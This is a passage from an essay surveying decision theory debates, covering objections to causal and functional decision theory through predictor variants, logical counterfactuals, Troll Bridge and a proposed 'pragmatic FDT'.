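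They discuss a case like that called Murder Lesion. An agent can shoot a despot, but 20% of people have a lesion that makes them both more likely to shoot and certain to miss. Shooting is worth −30 with the lesion and 10 without it, and not shooting is worth 0. If the details are filled in one way, an FDT agent shoots whenever her reasoning is in control, since the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. So an FDT agent doesn't always avoid acts that are bad news.

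### What causal decision theorists can say

Some causal decision theorists think their theory needs no repair. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* argues that the button case and others like it are not counterexamples, given what causalists already accept about Newcomb's problem. This argument has some force, because a two-boxer has already agreed to ignore what her act reveals about facts she can't change, so she needs a special reason to start caring about it in the button case. *Intentions and instability* argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* defends CDT against Murder Lesion with what it calls the Simple Response, and compares this with Joyce's and Arntzenius's treatments.

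These replies don't explain why a buyer should keep paying for boxes that she expects to regret buying. *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, by Solomon, comes closer. It discusses the Frustrater, a close relative of the adversarial offer in which the agent can choose a safe third option instead of two boxes. Solomon attributes the appeal of the safe option to risk aversion, which was a problem for theories of rational choice before CDT existed. A causalist can allow for risk aversion, or explain it away as a mistake, as she would anywhere else. This may well explain why declining feels right, but it doesn't remove the losses. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer is risk-neutral, and she can still expect to lose about $250 over a thousand rounds.

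Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that knowing the consequences of your choice in advance creates no new problems for CDT, because some of the supposed problems are about how to reason from suppositions and others are old problems in a new form. This argument is relevant to the agent who knows that Death will find her, but less so to the buyer, who doesn't know what is in either box and loses only on average.

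Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves describe an amendment that would let causalists refuse to buy either box and still two-box in Newcomb's problem. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities instead of one, including a set on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 is. If she judges each option by the probabilities that are worst for it, both purchases look bad and she declines. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because doing so is better by $1,000 whatever the probabilities are.

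This rule also does well against Death. If she considers every possible credence about his location, the worst case is $0 for staying and −$1 for fleeing, so she stays. In Random Coin, the worst case is $0 for either city and $499 for the coin, so she buys it. She still won't climb Olympus. But the rule is very cautious, and causalists would have to explain when an agent should use it instead of ordinary expected values.

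The most direct recent challenge to the betting argument is Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), which denies that a seller could predict someone who really deliberated as CDT requires. Suppose the agent's current choice is shown on a display and she can change it by pressing a button. A bell tells her that ten minutes remain, but she doesn't know exactly when her choice will become final. Each time she leans towards one option, the other looks better and she switches. Her final choice depends on the timing of her last few presses, which a stray thought about dinner might affect. She has in effect randomised without deciding to, so Neal argues that forbidding her to randomise amounts to forbidding her to use CDT.

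Neal makes this argument about another unstable problem, in which the agent also bets on whether the predictor was right, and concludes that even 80% accuracy would require simulating the agent's thoughts in detail. Neal leaves open whether the argument extends to the adversarial offer. If it does, the seller loses, because an unpredictable buyer gains 50 cents a round.

But the seller needs only a slight edge, so Neal would have to show that the seller can't do even a little better than chance. The rock-paper-scissors program suggests that she often could against ordinary people, although Neal could reply that they don't deliberate for long enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that a buyer might be a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read. The seller can run such a program beforehand and see which box it buys, however many times it revises its choice. A causalist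 would then have to say that no program of this kind can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

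## When a prediction counts as depending on the agent's algorithm

An FDT agent leaves the $20 bill because she thinks Omega's prediction depends on her algorithm. But a predictor can be right nearly all the time without looking at her algorithm, and then leaving the bill does not help her avoid the penalty. FDT's advice therefore depends on how Omega makes its predictions as well as how often they are right.

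### Four predictors with the same record

Suppose the tempting act, X, is worth 1,000 to the agent and the bombing is as bad for her as losing 1,000,000. An FDT agent refrains from X if setting her output to X raises the chance of a bombing by more than 0.001. She might face any of four predictors, each of which has predicted correctly for 99% of the people it has judged.

The first predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's algorithm and is wrong only when the computer malfunctions. The chance of a bombing is 0.99 if her output is X and 0.01 if it is "refrain", so she refrains.

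The second predictor is a shrewd judge of character who has talked to her for an hour. He sometimes works out how she will reason, but mostly judges by her looks and manner. If he works out her reasoning in one case in ten, setting her output to X raises the chance of a bombing by 0.1, which is a hundred times the increase needed to make her refrain.

The third predictor checks for a gene that inclines people to do X. The agent's output has no effect on her genes, so she does X. The fourth bases its prediction on nationality, as in the example from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in which Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Her output can't change her nationality either, so she again does X.

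| How Omega predicts | Rise in the chance of a bombing if her output is X | FDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs her algorithm | 0.98 | Refrains | Refrains |
| Judges her character | 0.1 | Refrains | Refrains |
| Reads a gene | 0 | Does X | Refrains, unless she can already tell whether she has the gene |
| Goes by nationality | 0 | Does X | Does X, if she knows her nationality and Omega's method |

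A CDT agent does X in all four cases. But if someone warned her a week ahead, she would want to bind herself not to do X before meeting the simulator or the judge of character. She would have no reason to bind herself in the other two cases, because no commitment changes a gene or a passport. So Yudkowsky's test for telling a predictor from a lesion divides the cases the same way FDT does.

FDT's advice can also switch back when the agent is cleverer than the simulator and can tell whether she is being simulated. FDT then advises her to leave the bill in the simulation and pick it up in real life, much as the program with one changed comment took both boxes.

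MacAskill thinks most predictors resemble the last two. A predictor might know how you have acted before, or might have painted the transparent box green because green is your favourite colour and you will struggle to leave it behind. Neither method involves running your algorithm. He concludes that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was supposed to be the reason to adopt FDT. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this. MacAskill replied that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

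This objection is weaker than it looks. If the agent knows that Omega only checks passports, one-boxing loses most of its appeal, and even an EDT agent who knows her own nationality takes both boxes. An FDT agent who knows only that Omega is nearly always right has to consider how it might work. With the payoffs above, she takes one box if she thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that Omega runs a 99% accurate simulation rather than just reading some trait. She will therefore one-box in many cases where she would two-box if she knew how the predictor worked. MacAskill is right, though, that her answer depends on a guess about Omega's methods that many one-boxers would consider irrelevant.

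### How sharp the switch is

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice jumps implausibly. In his example, a physical process, S, inclines people to one-box and also puts money in their boxes by a mindless mechanism. FDT recommends two-boxing here, as it recommends smoking in the lesion case. But if somebody looks at S, sees that it will make a person one-box, and fills the box for that reason, FDT's defenders will presumably recommend one-boxing, because somebody is now making a prediction. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that this should matter so much, and asks what happens if the person filling the boxes only half understands what they are doing.

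He then imagines a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice from taking both boxes to taking one.

FDT's defenders don't have to accept the first argument. FDT's recommendation depends on whether what the predictor reads would have been different if the agent's algorithm had returned something else. A clerk who fills the boxes according to a gene test is still relying on a gene, so if S is a gene, it makes no difference how well he understands the job. But FDT recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is a mindless machine that reads S, provided S is part of the agent's reasoning about the boxes.

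The second argument assumes that a process either depends on her algorithm or doesn't, but dependence can be partial, as it is with an unreliable calculator. The figure in the table could therefore fall gradually from 0.98 to 0. FDT's advice would switch at 0.001, where the two options are equally good, so she would lose almost nothing by choosing the wrong one near that point. CDT and EDT also switch abruptly when a price passes some threshold. A harder problem is that somebody has to say how far a half-finished predictor depends on her algorithm, and FDT doesn't include a way to measure this.

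### Two calculators

A deeper worry is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Given 6288 + 1048, ours displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. But if people there use a minus sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is correct.

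Whether a simulation of the agent runs her algorithm also depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs, and MacAskill considers the choice of interpretation arbitrary. FDT would then recommend one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another.

One LessWrong commenter answered that the calculators run the same algorithm in the sense that matters, because knowing what one displays helps you work out what the other displays. This is easy to miss because we already know what the calculators will show. An agent who is still deciding doesn't know what she will do, but she can suppose that her code returns "one-box" and work out what this implies about the prediction, whatever notation the predictor uses.

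The commenter denied that this was an appeal to statistical correlation and illustrated it with twins in a prisoner's dilemma. One twin sits in a red room and runs on a program written in the language C. The other sits in a blue room and runs on a program in "c", which is the same language except that capital and small letters have swapped meanings. The first twin reasons as follows:

1. Suppose FDT cooperates in my situation. Then there is a step-by-step record of the computation that ends in "cooperate".
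2. If I swap "red" and "blue" throughout that record, it is still a valid computation. So FDT also cooperates when it is in the blue room and its twin is in the red one.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does. So my twin cooperates.
4. By the same argument, if FDT defects here, my twin defects too. Mutual cooperation is better, so I cooperate.

The argument shows that a change of notation alone needn't confuse an FDT agent. It is less useful in the case of the judge of character, because his hunches don't translate exactly into the agent's reasoning.

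MacAskill also worries about finding too many copies of the agent's algorithm. On most accounts, a physical process runs an algorithm if its physical states can be matched with the algorithm's steps. Such matches are easy to find, so one process may be running a great many algorithms at once. Suppose part of the US economy matched the agent's algorithm. If she imagined her algorithm returning a different output, she would also have to imagine a different economy, and she might leave the $20 bill to prevent a recession.

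The commenter's test also rules out contrived matches between her algorithm and the economy. If someone could make the match only by first finding out what the economy did, knowing her own output wouldn't help her predict the economy. If a match did let her work out the economy's behaviour from her own choice, it would be less obvious that she should ignore it.

Bentham's Bulldog adds a puzzle in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to her until the game, and who then defects. If she defects too, they seem to be running the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. But if she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should have defected. The puzzle arises only if their final choices determine whether they are running the same algorithm. If they are deterministic and have the same inputs, they can't choose differently.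 If chance can make them choose differently, their choices were already only imperfectly linked, and she can allow for that in her calculations.

Another of Bentham's Bulldog's examples has two predictors that always agree. One reads a gene, and the other runs a simulation that is wrong exactly when the gene and the agent's choice don't match. Bentham's Bulldog says that FDT recommends taking two boxes with the first predictor and one box with the second, which seems arbitrary. A LessWrong commenter replied that FDT recommends two boxes in both cases, because the simulation's result follows the gene whatever FDT recommends. The commenter is right if the result would still have matched the gene had the agent's algorithm returned something else. If the two have merely happened to agree so far, the result may depend on her algorithm.

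### Supposing that a computation returned something else

The twins' argument has the same difficulty, because it starts from the assumption that FDT cooperates. If FDT in fact defects, that assumption is a logical counterfactual, and it isn't clear what would follow from it.

Schwarz has three worries about such suppositions. The first is that they imply too much. Mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction, accepting whatever follows along the way. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing when it actually recommends one-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million and a round square.

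His second worry is that this kind of supposition makes an agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. An agent who supposes that her algorithm returned something else should still be certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that it didn't. She is then certain of some facts while denying what they imply. This casts doubt on the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected-value maximisation from conditions on preferences and beliefs, also applies to FDT.

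The third is whether FDT would still return the same output for a lost wallet if it returned a different output for the $20 bill. If not, an agent might leave the bill because of the advantages of handing in wallets. MacAskill has a related complaint. When he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he gets a world with no atoms or electrons, which doesn't help him choose between boxes.

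Schwarz asks why the agent can't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who does X, which is an ordinary possibility because some agents do X. Bentham's Bulldog identifies a problem with a similar repair. If the agent learned that her algorithm was disposed to do X, she would expect to have the gene for doing X, so she would not do X when facing the gene reader. She would also give up smoking in the lesion case, which FDT's defenders consider a mistake.

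She could try to avoid this by counting only what she would expect other algorithms to return. But suppose an algorithm checks whether she has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice is now evidence about another algorithm's output, so she again refrains from smoking.

Bentham's Bulldog concludes that FDT doesn't determine what to do even in Newcomb's problem. A predictor will hardly ever run exactly the agent's algorithm, and nobody has said how a similar algorithm's output would change if hers returned something it can't return. For example, her brother and a near-perfect copy of her both reason somewhat as she does, but it is unclear which of their outputs would change.

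Supporters of logical decision theory had already asked much the same question. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, described an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. A person can easily draw a diagram in which the opponent's choice depends on the agent's algorithm and on a random event, but it is much harder to say how the agent could find the right diagram herself, especially when other algorithms correlate with hers without referring to it. They wrote that it wasn't clear such questions were meaningful.

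Both sides agree that there is a gap but disagree about whether it is fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the supposition may be contradictory. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow range of such questions, about how predictions of her would change. The comparison helps their case, but mathematicians usually reason this way when they don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent who knows she will leave the bill has to suppose something she already knows is false.

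Several LessWrong commenters replied that causal decision theorists have unsettled questions of their own. One found Pearl's definitions of causation fairly circular, since it is hard to say what an intervention fundamentally is. Lewis's account of "if" relies on the idea of a closest possible world, and another commenter asked whether there is any fact about which world is closest to ours. Soares and Fallenstein also consider CDT incomplete, because it treats the agent's act as a single event. A real act comes from transistors or neurons, and a machine may overheat while working out what to do.

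The comparison is fair up to a point, because a theory can be useful before anyone has settled its foundations. But CDT leaves less unsettled. It asks the agent to suppose that she does something possible, and experimenters can often test causal claims by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes. Soares and Fallenstein themselves say that the diagram for a logical decision theory is significantly harder to construct than the one for CDT.

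### How a bad supposition misleads an agent

In the cosmic-ray problem, an EDT agent takes $1 instead of $100 because she fears that taking the $100 would mean a ray had struck her. She does this only if she is already extremely sure that she won't take the $100 unless a ray strikes her. If a ray strikes one agent in a billion, she must think the chance of her taking the $100 without being struck is below about nine in a billion.

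Once she is that sure, she has no way within EDT to correct the belief. She takes the $1 as she expected, and the few times she takes the $100, a ray really has hit her. Soares points out that you can control an EDT agent by telling her this sort of fact about herself. If you tell a CDT or FDT agent that she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her, she takes it anyway and proves you wrong. The EDT agent errs because she confuses what would cause her to take the $100 with what taking it would cause.

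An agent that uses proofs, as modal UDT does, can make a similar mistake. Soares and Fallenstein apply a proof-based procedure to a program that always returns "Low", where "High" is worth 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. The axioms of arithmetic prove that this program never returns "Med", so they also prove every statement that begins "if it returns Med", including "if it returns Med, it gets 3". The procedure may therefore pick "Med" as the program's best option.

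They note that the procedure avoids this trap when it chooses for itself, for the same reason that a modal UDT agent facing an evil problem can't prove which box she will take. But this kind of agent fails in another way on Troll Bridge, a problem due to Sam Eisenstat. She wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. She gets 10 if she crosses safely and 0 if she stays. If she crosses and the axioms of arithmetic are inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and she gets −10. She chooses by proof, as modal UDT does, and her default is to stay.

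The derivation applies Löb's theorem to the statement "if she crosses, she gets −10". By this theorem, if the axioms prove that a statement's provability implies its truth, they also prove the statement.

1. Suppose she crosses, and suppose the axioms prove that crossing pays −10.
2. She crosses only after proving that crossing pays at least as much as staying. So the axioms also prove that crossing pays 0 or 10.
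3. It can't pay both amounts, so the axioms imply that she doesn't cross. But she does cross, and the axioms can prove this too by following her program step by step. So they are inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and she gets −10.
5. This whole argument can be carried out in arithmetic. So the axioms prove that if "crossing pays −10" is provable, it is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove that crossing pays −10.

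She finds this proof, sees that staying gives her 0, and stays. Yet the axioms are consistent as far as anyone knows, and an agent who walked across would get 10.

Her caution is understandable, because an agent who needs proofs can't prove that her own axioms are consistent. Her reason for not crossing is much stranger, because she is certain that the bridge would blow up if she stepped onto it, when she ought to be unsure. She reasons as if her stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

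Letting her weigh probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she compares expected payoffs, but crosses automatically if she becomes certain that she won't. This "chicken rule" stops her from ruling out an option by proving that she won't take it. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever she crosses because of that rule, a similar derivation makes her certain that crossing is bad. She would stay even if the explosion left her only 0.000001 worse off. In another version, an agent who learns from experience crosses safely many times, then discovers the proof and never crosses again.

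Some people find her reasoning sensible, because she would cross only if she had proved that crossing was safe, and only an inconsistent reasoner could prove that. The best reply is that a chess player should work out where a move leads before deciding that only a fool would make it. If she starts by assuming that the move would show she had gone mad, she may reject a good move because she expects to play terribly afterwards. It is less clear that an agent who can find only finitely many proofs would refuse to cross in Troll Bridge, because Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply to her.

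Troll Bridge resembles the smoking lesion in that an inner fault both encourages an act and causes harm. In both cases the agent treats her own act as evidence and infers what else must be true. The twins' argument also starts from a supposed output and deduces what follows, so it needs a way to exclude deductions of this kind.

### Pragmatic FDT

In 2026 the defender of FDT who compared Bomb to ransomware, a published academic decision theorist, proposed a version that tries to do without a theory of logical counterfactuals. The proposal concedes that FDT as it stands relies on an undefined idea of when two algorithms are the same. A "pragmatic FDT" agent decides in four steps:

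1. Work out what CDT recommends and how much it is worth.
2. Look for processes in the world that probably match her own decision process once she relabels the inputs and outputs.
3. For each match, find the rule from inputs to choices that would do best if adopting it also set the other process. Weight the result by the probability that the match is real, and assume that otherwise the world behaves as CDT says.
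4. Follow the best of these rules if it beats CDT's recommendation. If none does, do what CDT recommends.

The two calculators match because adding or removing a minus sign turns one display into the other. A match can be partial, as when two negotiators match only in how they respond to a very low offer. The agent can look for matches by comparing code, testing many inputs to see where two processes differ, or running randomised trials to check whether Omega is just reading a gene. She can ignore the economy unless someone finds a match that she could use.

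She refrains from X when Omega simulates her, and does X when it reads a gene or a passport. The proposal says that she should usually two-box against a perceptive human, because gut instinct is limited. That conclusion seems hasty, because by her own third step she should refrain from X if she thinks the chance that the human follows her reasoning is greater than one in a thousand.

This is a reasonable guide for an agent who has to act before philosophers settle what a computation is. But it makes the right choice depend on how good she is at finding matches, so two agents with the same values and the same predictor may both be right even if they choose differently. When she finds no match, she also has CDT's faults. For example, if she can't tell how the seller in the adversarial offer makes predictions, she buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

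The third step still requires her to consider what would happen if she adopted rules that she won't adopt. The proposal limits how far she may reason from such a supposition, so that she stops before reaching a contradiction. This may well work in ordinary cases, but the proposal's author admits that an Omega could defeat her by rewarding whichever option she ranks second.
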